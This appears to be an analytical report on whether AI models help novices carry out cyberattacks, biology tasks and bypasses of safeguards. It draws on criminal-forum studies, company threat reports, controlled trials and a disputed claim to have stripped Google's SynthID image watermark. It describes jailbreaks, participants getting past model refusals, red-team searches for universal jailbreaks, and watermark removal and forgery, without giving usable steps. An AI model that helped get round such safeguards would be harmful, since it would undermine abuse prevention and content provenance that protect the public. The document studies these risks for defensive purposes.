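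Prices offer some further evidence. In 2023 one seller charged $1 for a fake nude picture of any woman the customer chose, or $75 for 90. People would be unlikely to pay for this if every image generator made such pictures on request, so Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking prices to measure how well safeguards hold. But prices could also rise because of higher demand or fall because of more competition between sellers, so the measure would need some count of sales too.

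In the first half of 2026, forum users widely adopted Claude for coding, as the legitimate software industry had. Newcomers still complained that they needed expertise to get anything useful from it. Jailbreaks became more elaborate, which the researchers take as a sign that the companies' countermeasures were working. Requests for and offers of AI-related services also increased, including services that remove the watermarks the main AI models add to images. The study doesn't report how many people used these services or whether the watermark removal worked.

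In 2026, users often announced that they had finished a program with AI help, then complained that they couldn't make money from it. This change fits vibercrime better than the earlier threads did. The study doesn't separate these users by skill, but if many were beginners, building programs had become easier and finding customers was now the obstacle.

### Unskilled offenders in company reports

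Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) states that people with few technical skills had used AI for work, such as developing ransomware, that would previously have taken years of training. Its main example is a seller in Britain who advertised ransomware on criminal forums from at least January 2025, for $400 to $1,200 a package. Anthropic judged from the seller's use of Claude that they appeared unable to write the complex parts or fix problems alone. The company banned the account and added new ways to detect malware on its platform.

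An incapable person would rely on Claude for every difficult step, but a capable person in a hurry might do the same. The report also doesn't say how many buyers or victims there were, so it is unclear how successful the product was. If the judgement that the seller lacked skill is right, the case matters beyond one seller because Claude helped a non-expert make a packaged tool that any buyers could then use without a model.

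The evidence of low skill is better for a group of North Korean workers who used false identities to get remote jobs at technology companies. They depended on Claude for basic programming and for writing to colleagues. Anthropic illustrates this dependence with simulated messages asking how to use Outlook and what a smiley face means. About 80% of the group's use was consistent with holding a job, and public reporting placed such workers at Fortune 500 companies. Their predecessors had years of specialised training. The case shows that a model can enable an unskilled person to do routine programming, but it is weaker evidence about attacks on defended systems because the fraud involved ordinary software work.

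Two other cases in the same report seem to involve people with relevant experience rather than novices. In one, a person used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations in about a month and demanded ransoms that sometimes exceeded $500,000. Anthropic says this one operator had the impact of a whole team, but the operator had given Claude a set of preferred methods, which suggests experience. The other case appears under the heading "No-code malware", but it involves a developer with strong knowledge of how Windows works.

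AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking person or small group that broke into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026, using AI models from at least two companies. The attacker left plans, program code and working notes on a publicly accessible server, which gave AWS evidence of the attacker's abilities. The files recorded repeated failures against well-protected systems. The attacker couldn't adapt when conditions differed from the AI's plan, and moved on to easier victims. AWS rated the attacker's own skill as "low-to-medium", but Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Cyber Threat Actor Uses GenAI to Compromise Fortinet Firewalls* (2026) called the attacker "low-skilled".

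This is the most convincing of the cases, because the notes include what went wrong and aren't limited to one chatbot's records. AWS saw no sign that the attacker had exploited a flaw in the firewalls. The victims had weak passwords and no second login check, so a person with ordinary scanning tools might have reached some of them without AI. AWS argues that the amount of custom software would normally point to a well-resourced team. That is good evidence that AI let the attacker work at a larger scale, but it doesn't show how many of the 600 devices the attacker would have missed without a model.

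By September 2026 Anthropic had gone further, with a heading in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that reads "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". The report describes a lone French-speaking hacktivist, a person who hacks for a political cause, who targeted 42 political parties, media outlets and related organisations and broke into at least 14. The hacktivist also built a search service that exposed people linked to a political movement. Anthropic infers from such cases that AI has closed the gap between individuals and state-backed teams, but it gives no direct evidence that this person lacked skill. The hacktivist had built custom tools and used a previously undocumented flaw, so working alone is not evidence of low skill in this case.

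The case resembles the stand-alone complex more closely than anything on the forums does. Anthropic also reports that several groups used attack-agent software that anyone can download for free. If that software works for people who don't understand it, the packaging stage may have already begun, even though the CrimeBB researchers found no market for it.

### Skill and risk across 832 banned accounts

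*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) tried to assess how much skill matters in general, which individual cases can't show. It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, and gives each a risk score from 0 to 100 that combines the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible harm. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second.

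Technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score, so it accounts for about 8% of the variation in risk (0.28 squared). According to ITPro's *Anthropic warns AI is helping lower the bar for up-and-coming hackers*, the least skilled users applied about 16 attack techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. AI seems to have nearly erased the advantage of skill.

The selection of accounts weakens that reading. Guru and colleagues chose accounts with enough detail to classify the techniques. A beginner who gave up after three failed requests would not have left enough detail, and leaving such people out makes skill look less important than it is. The count of techniques also covers what people used the model for, whether or not an attack succeeded. The score measures how worrying a case is and doesn't predict success. The researchers acknowledge that better detection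 may explain part of the rise from 33% to 56%.

### Why OpenAI and Anthropic disagree

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), published two months after Anthropic's August report, reached a much less alarming conclusion. OpenAI had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, including scams and influence operations as well as hacking. In the hacking cases, its models refused openly malicious requests, and most of the help they gave was with tasks that could have been innocent, such as modifying code. OpenAI found no evidence that the models had given attackers new capabilities, and Scripps News quotes it as describing the gains as "incremental efficiency gains".

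The two companies were partly answering different questions, since OpenAI asked whether attackers had obtained anything they couldn't have got from public sources, while Anthropic asked whether the person could have done the work alone. A model that turns public instructions for ransomware into working code for someone who can't program provides no new capability by OpenAI's standard but a great deal by Anthropic's. Anthropic's question is better for counting new attackers, provided the baseline includes everything the person could use without AI, but neither company measured such a baseline.

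OpenAI also describes users who asked questions that required deep knowledge of Windows, and others whom it called technically competent but unsophisticated. These users already had working methods, so they had less to gain from chatbots than beginners did. OpenAI's next report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), mainly covers scams and influence operations, so it adds little about novice hackers.

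### What each source misses

Forum archives record only what people choose to discuss in public. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that successful users may keep quiet and that activity may have moved to Discord or Telegram. They argue that real gains would still have produced a visible trade in tools, guides and services, as earlier innovations did. That argument is reasonable for packaged tools but weaker for AI, because an offender who can get a program by asking an AI for it has no need to buy one. When forum users asked for certain kinds of bot, others told them to use the mainstream companies' agents, and no market developed. The absence of a market is therefore weak evidence that AI isn't helping.

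Company reports have the reverse problem, because they contain successes without the number of attempts. A company could publish the same five cases of unskilled people carrying out serious attacks whether 20 out of 100 such people had succeeded or 20 out of 100,000. Anthropic warns that its September cases "aren't typical misuse" and are the most notable it found. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company finds cases through its own detection tools and enforcement team, outside partners and public sources, so its reports leave out anyone not found in these ways. Careless offenders are probably easier to find. Amazon could study its attacker so closely only because the attacker had left the files exposed, and a more skilled person using the same models might have stayed hidden.

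A single company also sees only part of an operation. OpenAI could not verify what its users did outside ChatGPT, and its report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that offenders combine different models with ordinary tools. A company may therefore overrate its own model's contribution, or miss a harmful project because each separate request looked innocent. Commercial interest may also affect how companies present their findings. Hughes and colleagues point out that security firms benefit from making small experiments look like a major trend.

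Despite these biases, the forums and Amazon's files both show that low-skill users could get a model to produce code and plans but got stuck when something failed in a way they didn't understand. This supports an intermediate view that AI lets some unskilled people attack many weak targets, while well-defended ones remain out of their reach.

That limit may not last, because agents such as the one Sperisen and colleagues tested can increasingly check and repair their own work. Most of the forum threads that the researchers read closely are older than those agents. Even in its September report, which covers activity up to August 2026, Anthropic found no hacking with its stronger Fable and Mythos models. The company credits those models' safeguards with greatly reducing harmful use, but the report would look the same if misuse had gone undetected.

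## Controlled trials of novices with and without AI

Controlled trials can show what people would have achieved without AI, which forum archives and company reports can't. Researchers give some participants AI models and the others only the ordinary internet, then compare the two groups. Three such trials with novices came out in 2026, all using models from 2025. AI helped novices a great deal with written biology questions, but its effect on hacking exercises and laboratory work was small or uncertain. The trials provide little evidence on whether AI helps novices defeat safeguards, because safeguards came up only as obstacles to other tasks.

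### Hacking exercises

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) commissioned the RAND trial to measure how much AI helps people below expert level carry out cyberattacks. Between September 2025 and January 2026, Aguirre and colleagues gave 157 participants three practice attacks, each a series of questions leading to a completed attack. Half could use models such as OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, and the other half worked without AI. Participants had eight hours, according to Sperisen and colleagues, and some of the more technical ones had a background in cybersecurity.

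AI's effect on completing a whole chain was mostly not statistically significant. The results for the two harder chains are hard to interpret because almost nobody finished them. If nobody finishes a chain with or without AI, the measured uplift is zero, even if AI helped people get from the first question to the second-last. Only the easiest chain allows a useful comparison, and the gains mentioned earlier, 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for technical participants, come from that chain.

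Aguirre and colleagues suggest this may be "skill-levelling", in which AI helps the least skilled most. That would make sense, since people who can already do an exercise have little to gain from help with it. The researchers think novices gained most on the first questions because AI gave them a mix of basic skills and motivation to keep going, but the trial can't separate the two.

A hacking competition had the opposite result. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports figures from the security training company Hack The Box, which compared 120 teams using AI agents with 958 human-only teams over three days and 36 challenges. Experienced teams gained a lot from AI, while less skilled teams did worse with it. The competition was not a randomised trial, so the teams with AI may have differed from the others in ways that affected their scores.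 But RAND's evidence that AI narrows skill gaps is also weak, mainly because its trial was small.

### What a trial of 157 people can detect

Suppose that 10% of novices finish an exercise without AI and 28% finish it with AI, a gain of 18 points. A trial has 80% power if it would detect a real effect of that size four times out of five. With the usual 5% significance threshold, the number of people needed in each group is

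n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

where *p₀* and *p₁* are the success rates without and with AI, and *p̄* is their average. Here *p̄* is 0.19, so the two terms in the square brackets are about 1.09 and 0.45. Their sum squared is 2.37, and dividing that by 0.18² gives about 73 people per group.

The number depends heavily on how many people succeed without AI:

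| Success without AI | Success with AI | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28% | 73 |
| 40% | 58% | 120 |
| 5% | 10% | 434 |

RAND's trial had about 78 people per group, just enough to detect the first row's rise from 10% to 28% if all of them had been novices. If half were novices, each group had about 39 novices, and the chance of detecting that rise falls to 53%. If a third were novices, it falls to 38%. A trial of this size could easily miss a real effect on novices, so a non-significant result is weak evidence that AI doesn't help them.

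With 39 novices per group and success rates of 40% and 58%, the 95% interval for the estimated 18-point gain would run from a loss of about 4 points to a gain of about 40. The comparison between novices and technical participants is even less certain because it combines the uncertainty of two estimates. With about 39 people in each of the four groups, the 13-point difference between the two gains would be roughly one standard error, and chance often produces differences of that size.

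### Written biology tasks

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found much larger gains. The trial, by Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, had 57 participants with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. Ten, mostly from the humanities and social sciences, answered written questions over two months, alternating between using AI and not using it. The other 47, who had a scientific or technical background and could program, did longer computer-based tasks, usually one each, either with or without AI.

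Participants without AI could search the web and read papers but had to avoid AI summaries in search results. Those with AI could use models from several companies and compare their answers. Time limits ranged from 90 minutes for most question sets to 13 hours for the longest task.

AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, after adjustment for differences between people and questions. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but these figures are ratios of odds, where odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The ratio of the two accuracies is about 3.5. Starting from 5%, the ends of the interval correspond to accuracies of about 12% and 27%.

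That is a large and statistically clear improvement, even though novices with AI got more than four in five answers wrong. Scores were low partly because many questions asked participants to pick out every true statement from a list of four to ten, and one mistake made the whole answer wrong. Novices with AI also came closer to the right answer under a measure that gave partial credit.

The benefit of AI varied a lot between tasks. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of troubleshooting questions, the average score rose from 5.1% without AI to 27.7% with it. On one programming task it rose from 16.7% to 77.8%, while on another everyone in both groups scored zero. On the longest task, novices with AI scored slightly lower than those without (53.4% against 58.2%), but the difference was not significant.

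Zhang and colleagues think AI made no difference on the longest task because they had given every participant the key research paper, so nobody needed AI to find it. If they are right, a stronger baseline can remove uplift, much as a free packaged tool would. This is only one example, though, with about 15 participants and instructions that accidentally left out a required section.

#### Comparisons with experts and with AI alone

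Novices with AI outscored human experts on three of the four question sets with expert results. On the Virology Capabilities Test, for example, they averaged 27.7% against the experts' 22.2%. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and couldn't use AI, while the novices had up to 90 minutes. The comparison shows that novices with AI and more time can outscore experts on these questions, but not that they have acquired the experts' skill.

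AI models working alone often did better than novices using them. On a set of molecular biology questions, models alone scored 49.2%, while novices with AI scored 25.3%. Novices could have improved their scores by copying the models' answers more often, and about 80% asked a model for a direct answer at some point. Much of the measured uplift may therefore come from novices passing on the model's answers rather than from what they learned.

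On one question set, novices seemed to add to what the AI could do alone. Novices with AI scored 27.8% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions, while the best model alone scored 21.1%. However, the result may not be reliable, because the questions were available online and the researchers stopped collecting data on that set early after a few participants found them.

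Participants were also bad at judging whether they had succeeded, though they were better at it with AI. When they said they were 100% confident, they were right about 45% of the time with AI and 35% without it.

### Laboratory work

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes the third trial, which tested whether AI helps people do hands-on laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them all four hours of training in using language models. They randomly assigned 77 to work with AI and the internet, and 76 to work with the internet alone. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five tasks without help from staff. The staff who assessed the results didn't know who had used AI.

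Four novices with AI and five without completed all three core tasks, the trial's main outcome. The success ratio was 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the data are consistent with AI greatly lowering the success rate or greatly raising it. The researchers had planned the trial assuming that about 19% would succeed without AI and 40% with it. Because the actual success rate was much lower, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

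The researchers also combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Under the model, the probability that AI helps at all was 85.5%. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, and it predicts success at a single task rather than the whole workflow, so the estimate is not the trial's main result. The top of the interval is probably more useful, because it suggests that AI's average benefit was unlikely to be more than about 2.6-fold.

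There were some signs of a modest benefit. On the cell-culture task, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. Those with AI also succeeded about six days sooner. When the researchers broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 separate results would be, because the steps aren't independent. Anyone who reaches the fifth step has already passed the first four, so an early lead can carry through the rest of a task.

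Participants with AI sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but those who used it most did not do significantly better. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. During the trial, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

### Why written and physical tasks gave different answers

The biology trials used mostly the same generation of models, so differences between models probably don't explain the gap in results. The gap more likely comes from how much work remained after the model had answered. A novice answering a written question only has to recognise or copy a correct answer, while a novice in a laboratory still has to carry out the instructions, notice when something goes wrong and repeat the work. Anthropic similarly argues, about its own models' high scores on biology tests,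 that a quiz alone can't establish risk and that evaluations need real people in realistic scenarios.

In written questions, specialists have also already chosen the relevant facts and put them in the right technical terms, so a novice can paste the whole question into the model. Laboratory participants received only a broad goal and had to work out what to ask. They were also unlikely to spot the models' mistakes. On one task, people with AI requested materials sooner than those without it but were no more likely to request the right ones, because the models often gave wrong details. Some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading, which would explain why YouTube was so popular.

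The time available may also matter. AI is good at finding and summarising information quickly, which is a big advantage with a 90-minute limit. Over eight weeks, someone without AI can find much of the same information, so part of the advantage disappears. The baseline was therefore stronger in the laboratory trial, although both control groups could use the internet.

Part of the gap also comes from how the trials measured success. The laboratory trial's main outcome required success at three tasks. Suppose a novice has a 40% chance at each task without AI and 48% with it, and the chances are independent. The chance of completing all three rises from 6.4% to 11.1%, a large relative gain. But a trial would need about 575 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting this increase, so the main result could fail to show a real but modest benefit on each task.

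The hacking exercises were entirely digital, but their results looked more like those from the laboratory. The participants had chatbots, so they still had to run each step and handle any problems themselves. The agents that Sperisen and colleagues later tested on the same exercises ran the steps themselves and solved all of them. The important distinction therefore seems to be whether the AI can do the work itself. Whether the work is physical seems to matter mainly because current agents can't do physical tasks.

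Bypassing an AI safeguard is also digital work, so a trial with agents might give results closer to those from the written tasks than to those from the laboratory, provided the agent can tell whether its attempts are working. An agent can usually check whether a jailbreak has worked, but not whether a watermark has been removed. Someone trying to remove a watermark could therefore be wrongly confident that they had succeeded, like the overconfident novices in the biology trial.

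### How often safeguards got in the way

Half of the participants with AI in the RAND trial met refusals. About 16 people, or a fifth of everyone with AI, needed three or more follow-up messages. The trial therefore measured the uplift from models with their safeguards on, and the same models might have helped more without them.

The laboratory trial used models with their filters switched off, so filters can't explain why AI helped so little. The trial also provides no evidence about how well filters work, so its modest results don't show that current safeguards are sufficient.

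Zhang and colleagues draw the strongest conclusion about safeguards. They report that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no indication of difficulty in overcoming them, and infer that safeguards "hardly even mitigate" dangerous use in realistic situations. The evidence is weaker than this suggests, because the researchers relied on free-text notes that participants wrote after each task and didn't ask directly about safeguards. A language model labelled the notes by topic, and the 89.6% are the participants whose notes contained no complaint that it labelled as being about safeguards.

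The figure doesn't show that nine in ten defeated a safeguard, because it may include people who never met a refusal as well as people who easily got past one and didn't mention it. It is reasonable evidence that few people struggled badly, since one of the suggested prompts asked when the AI had been unhelpful or frustrating, and a long struggle with refusals would probably have appeared in some of the notes.

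The labels also look unreliable. The language model applied the label "LLM refusal" to 24.7% of participants with AI and to 22.1% of those without it, who had no model that could refuse them. Either the label covers something other than a model's refusal, or the language model often applied it by mistake. The percentages also don't fit a total of 57 participants. They fit a total of 77 (89.6% would be 69 of 77), so the researchers probably counted some people more than once.

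Safeguards did affect results when models worked alone. On the longest task, two of the four models tested refused most or all of the requests, and Zhang and colleagues scored each refusal as zero. Participants who met such a refusal could try another company's model, as people outside a trial can, so one developer's strict refusals may achieve little while a comparable model elsewhere still answers. Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released under a stricter safety designation, became available only halfway through the trial, and only 11% of participants used it.

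Some participants had tested language models before, so although they were novices in biology, they may have had experience dealing with refusals. Complete beginners might have had more trouble.

### The missing trial

No published trial seems to have asked novices to defeat a safeguard, with and without AI, and counted how many succeeded. The follow-up messages in the RAND trial come closest to recording novices getting past refusals, but they don't measure uplift because the people without AI had no model to refuse them. A trial of uplift in jailbreaking would compare people trying to jailbreak a model with and without help from a second AI model.

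Penn State describes a study that covers part of the question. Ordinary users tried to make chatbots give biased answers, and the researchers kept only the 53 prompts that produced similar responses across models. This suggests people can find weaknesses in a chatbot's behaviour without technical methods. But the chatbots were the target rather than a source of help, and getting a biased answer may be much easier than getting dangerous instructions past a dedicated filter.

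*Script Kiddie Uplift* is a test of models, not the missing trial of novices that its title suggests. It gave ten models eight hacking tasks that unskilled attackers might attempt, divided into smaller steps, and found that the models rarely refused. Experts checked that the steps were feasible. This helps show what a novice could ask for, but not whether a novice could combine the steps, which is where many of the forum users and RAND's participants got stuck.

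AISI measures the strength of safeguards by recording how long its own specialist red-teamers need to find a universal jailbreak. According to the UK government, safeguards are improving, although every system AISI has tested remains vulnerable to some kind of bypass. Specialists' times are useful for comparing safeguards, but they can't be converted into the share of novices who would succeed, because a safeguard that takes an expert ten hours to bypass might stop every novice or, once someone publishes the method, almost none.

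### How quickly the results have aged

All three trials tested models from 2025, which newer ones have since surpassed. The clearest evidence comes from the hacking exercises, where Sperisen and colleagues used Claude Code with two models from Anthropic's 4.6 generation. A person had to step in only when programs stopped responding. In one case, an agent saved time and money by building on a different model's progress on the same target. That attempt was easier than a fresh start, but it doesn't change the overall result much, since the agents solved exercises that almost no human participant had finished.

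AISI measures the length of cybersecurity tasks that models can complete by how long the tasks take human experts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in February 2026 AISI estimated this length was doubling every 4.7 months, based on tasks that models complete 80% of the time. Three months earlier, it had estimated eight months. The newer rate means nearly sixfold growth in a year, compared with less than threefold at the earlier rate. AISI has since reported that a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of its cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks.

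These results measure models, and a novice may get less out of a model than a professional tester does. In the biology trial, novices with AI scored about half as well as the models alone on the molecular biology questions, though they did about as well as the models on some other sets. Agents should narrow that gap, because they leave fewer decisions to the user. RAND's finding that AI gave novices little help with complete attacks is therefore best treated as evidence of what people could do with chatbots in 2025.

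The laboratory result may hold for longer, since better models don't improve a novice's manual skill. But incorrect details from the models were one of the main problems in that trial, and newer models may make fewer such mistakes. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* warns against using its results as a worst-case estimate, because both the models and people's skill in using them are improving.

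## The claimed reverse-engineering of Google's SynthID image watermark

No published trial has measured whether AI helps novices defeat a safeguard, so the evidence comes from individual incidents, including one involving SynthID, the invisible watermark that Google DeepMind developed for AI-generated images. In April 2026 a software developer who goes by Aloshdenny published code that he said could strip the mark from images or insert it into others. Google denied that the code could reliably remove the mark, and nobody seems to have published an independent test. There is no public evidence that a language model helped him. Checks for SynthID have exposed several fakes whose makers left the mark in place.

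### How SynthID marks images

SynthID marks an image only after the AI model has generated it. A separate neural network, the encoder, makes slight changes to the image, and a matching decoder later checks for them. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining SynthID*, notes that this lets Google use one encoder for all its image models and retrain the decoder without changing those models.

The decoder checks whether an image has a watermark and separately tries to read a hidden message that can identify the customer or service that made the image. It can still detect the watermark when the message is too damaged to read. It can also return an inconclusive result if the evidence is unclear.

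DeepMind tested SynthID-O, the version it offers to partners, against 30 kinds of alteration, including compression, cropping and colour changes. It set the decoder to flag one unmarked image in 1,000 by mistake. With each kind of alteration at its most damaging, the decoder found 99.72% of the marks, compared with 83.37% for the next best method. When DeepMind combined several alterations at full strength, SynthID-O found 98.06%, compared with 55.96% for the strongest competing method.

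These figures show that the mark survives the treatment images usually get online. They are much weaker evidence of how it holds up against someone who studies it to attack it, as Aloshdenny did.

### What Aloshdenny claimed and what he conceded

Aloshdenny said that he had used neither neural networks nor inside access to Google's systems to work out how SynthID marks images. Weatherbed reported in The Verge article *Has Google’s AI watermarking system been reverse-engineered?* that he put this down to being unemployed and having "way too much free time". He published the code for anyone to use, along with a written account of the work.

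His own account was more modest than the claim that he had cracked the system. He couldn't delete the mark entirely and could at best confuse the decoder until "it gives up". He also called SynthID "genuinely good engineering".

If a remover leaves part of the watermark in an image, Google may be able to retrain the decoder to find it, even in altered copies already in circulation. Rijo reports that Google designed the system so that it could keep updating the decoder in response to new attacks. Retraining would not help if the remover had deleted the mark completely, though a user who only wants a picture to pass a check today may not care about the difference.

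It is also unclear what "gives up" means. The decoder might have reported that there was no mark, returned an inconclusive result, or found the mark but failed to read its message. Only the first result would make an AI-generated picture look as if it had never been marked.

Google spokesperson Myriam Khan told The Verge, "It is incorrect to say this tool can systematically remove SynthID watermarks." This is compatible with what Aloshdenny conceded. A tool that defeats the decoder on only some images doesn't remove watermarks systematically, but it could still help someone who wants to disguise a single picture. Khan's quoted reply doesn't address the claim that the code could add watermarks to other images.

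### What anyone tested

Weatherbed had not tried the code and could not vouch for it. The Verge's article includes one pair of before-and-after images, but Aloshdenny supplied them, and one pair can't show how often the method works. AI Productivity's *Google Disputes Claim That Its SynthID AI Watermark Was Reverse-Engineered* points out that neither Aloshdenny nor Google had produced a third-party test.

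Programmers who discussed the project online complained that Aloshdenny tested it with a detector he had built himself, not with Google's. That test is nearly circular, because if he had found only part of the watermark, his remover would erase that part and his detector would find no watermark, while Google's might still detect the rest.

Testing the code against Google's decoder would have been difficult in April 2026, because the public could use the decoder mainly through Gemini, Google's chatbot. According to Google's *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*, Gemini checks for the watermark and also uses "its own reasoning" to answer. A user might mistake Gemini's own judgment of an image for the decoder's result. In January, The Intercept (2026) asked Gemini several times about an image from a White House post on X. The first answer was that Google's AI tools had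 altered the image, and the third was that they had not made it.

Gemini had another fault that could have spoiled a before-and-after test. Schenk (2026), in *Google Gemini SynthID AI Watermark Detector Appears To Mix Up Results*, found that it could repeat its result for the first file when checking later files in the same chat. Google confirmed a fix on 16 July. If the fault already existed in April, anyone who uploaded an original and then an altered copy could have got the same result for both, even if the code had removed the watermark. If the chat had started with an unmarked picture, Gemini could have missed the watermark in later files, making a remover that didn't work look effective.

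Google's dedicated detector has been open to users worldwide since 7 October 2026 (Romero, 2026, *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally*), which makes a proper test easier. But a test now would not settle what the code could do in April, because Google may have changed the decoder since.

### Whether a language model helped

Neither Aloshdenny's quoted remarks nor The Verge's report shows that a language model helped him find the weakness or write the code. His statement that he used "no neural networks" describes the method, which a person could program with or without a chatbot. Some programmers suspected that AI had written the project's documentation, but even if it had, that would not show that it helped with the discovery.

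The case therefore can't be counted as AI uplift. Aloshdenny was also not a novice in the sense used here, because he was a software developer who built the method himself. If he worked without AI, the case belongs in the baseline, as an example of what a skilled amateur with time to spare could already attempt. If he used AI, it helped someone who could program, and how much it helped is unknown.

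The case could still matter for novices if Aloshdenny's code let them skip the difficult work. Weatherbed called the process "technically complex for non-developers" and concluded that script kiddies could not yet download a tool that would remove or add the mark. Aloshdenny had done some of the packaging, since programmers described the project as software that a user could install and run, but there was no evidence that it worked on Google's decoder.

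### SynthID in ordinary use

Google had watermarked more than 10 billion pieces of content by May 2025 and more than 20 billion by that November. Rijo reports that the total was over 100 billion images and videos by 19 May 2026. People had used the check in the Gemini app 50 million times, or about once for every 2,000 watermarked items. Checking has since become more common. *Google SynthID Detector Verifies OpenAI and Nvidia Content* (Voss, 2026) reports more than a million requests a day across Google's services, enough to reach 50 million in under two months.

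OpenAI also adopted SynthID for its images on 19 May. It had been attaching signed C2PA metadata since 2024, and its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) presents the watermark as a backup for when that metadata is lost. OpenAI released a public tool that checks images for both the watermark and the metadata.

Seven weeks later, this arrangement helped expose a widely shared hoax. On 7 July an account on X posted a picture that appeared to show the US senator Mitch McConnell on life support. McConnell had gone into hospital after an emergency call on 14 June, and people were already speculating about his health. *FAKE Photo Of Mitch McConnell On Life Support Was Generated Using OpenAI* (Payne, 2026) reports that the fact-checking site Lead Stories ran the picture through OpenAI's tool, which found a SynthID mark and identified the image as OpenAI's.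 On 8 July the fact-checkers at Snopes also found the mark, according to eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026). TNW's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* reports that the mark had survived as people took screenshots of the picture and shared them on Reddit and X.

Payne also noticed tubes that merged into each other, waxy skin and distorted machines, and found no credible news report of the scene. A careful fact-checker would probably have rejected the picture even without the watermark. But checking the watermark was quick and didn't require an eye for detail, which will matter more as image generators stop making such mistakes.

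More routine uses of SynthID get less attention. Full Fact's *Image of crowd doesn’t show last weekend’s Unite the Kingdom march* used the watermark to help debunk a picture that people had wrongly linked to a British march in May 2026. Snopes uses SynthID in nearly all its stories about fake images but advises against relying on it alone.

These successes all involve people who left the mark in place or failed to remove it. If someone removed the mark and used the image in a hoax, the record would not list it as a SynthID failure, so the published cases can't show what share of deceivers SynthID catches.

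### The easier way to avoid a watermark

A person who wants a fake picture without a SynthID mark can use a generator outside the programme instead of removing the mark. TNW points out that images from these generators, which include open-source models, never carry it. The availability of such generators probably limits the effect of a watermark remover more than the quality of Google's engineering does.

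Suppose people make 1,000 fake pictures, 600 with generators that use SynthID and 400 with others. At the detection rate DeepMind measured, the decoder would find about 598 and miss about 402, including the 400 that never had a mark. If one in ten users of the marked generators used a remover that always worked, the number missed would rise to about 462. Persuading the makers of the other generators to adopt the mark could therefore do far more good than making it harder to remove.

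The same comparison affects how much uplift a language model could provide. If a novice can get an unmarked picture from another generator in a few minutes, help with removing a watermark adds little to what they can do. That help would matter more to someone who already has a marked picture or wants the quality of a particular company's generator.

That balance is shifting as more companies adopt SynthID. OpenAI, Nvidia, Kakao and ElevenLabs use it, and Romero reports that Google's detector will soon cover Apple's models. As fewer good generators produce unmarked output, more people will have a reason to look for a watermark remover. Hughes and colleagues found that forum users were already offering removal services in the first half of 2026.

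### Marks on genuine pictures

Aloshdenny also claimed that he could insert the mark into other images. A forged mark could make a real photograph look AI-generated, which would help anyone who wanted to dismiss it as fake.

The McConnell story shows how this might work. On 12 July, five days after the hoax appeared, a real photograph of the senator in a rehabilitation facility was released. Some people on X said it was old or AI-generated. *Social media users spread conspiracy theories about Mitch McConnell after photo release* (McCullough, 2026) reports that several forensic experts found no sign of AI generation. If someone had circulated a copy with a convincing forged watermark, the kind of check that had exposed the hoax would have supported the false claim that the photograph was AI-generated.

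A detector can wrongly label an image as AI-made even when no one has forged a watermark. In October, Full Fact (2026) reported that Google's tool had labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them said they weren't. Google then updated the detector, which suggests a fault in the tool. The five cases are not evidence that anyone had forged a watermark.

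Even a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 would wrongly flag about 500 images a day if a detector checked a million images daily and half of them had no watermark. A journalist who gets a positive result therefore needs other evidence before calling a photograph fake.

### What a watermark is for

Academic teams have removed image watermarks with tools that experts built. Whether this means watermarks have failed depends on what they are supposed to do. In TRAILS's *Researchers Tested AI Watermarks—and Broke All of Them*, Soheil Feizi, a computer scientist who took part in such work, doubts that companies should spend resources on them. He suggests people may have to accept that they can't reliably identify AI-generated images.

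Tom Goldstein, another computer scientist, sees watermarking as a way to reduce harm. "It's OK to have a system that can only detect some things," Goldstein says, because it can catch less sophisticated fakes even if experts get past it. In an announcement, Google DeepMind (2024) similarly wrote that SynthID "isn't built to directly stop motivated adversaries", although it could make misuse harder. The remark seems to be about text watermarks, but Aloshdenny takes the same view of the image version, which he thinks is "trying to raise the cost of misuse high enough that most people don't bother".

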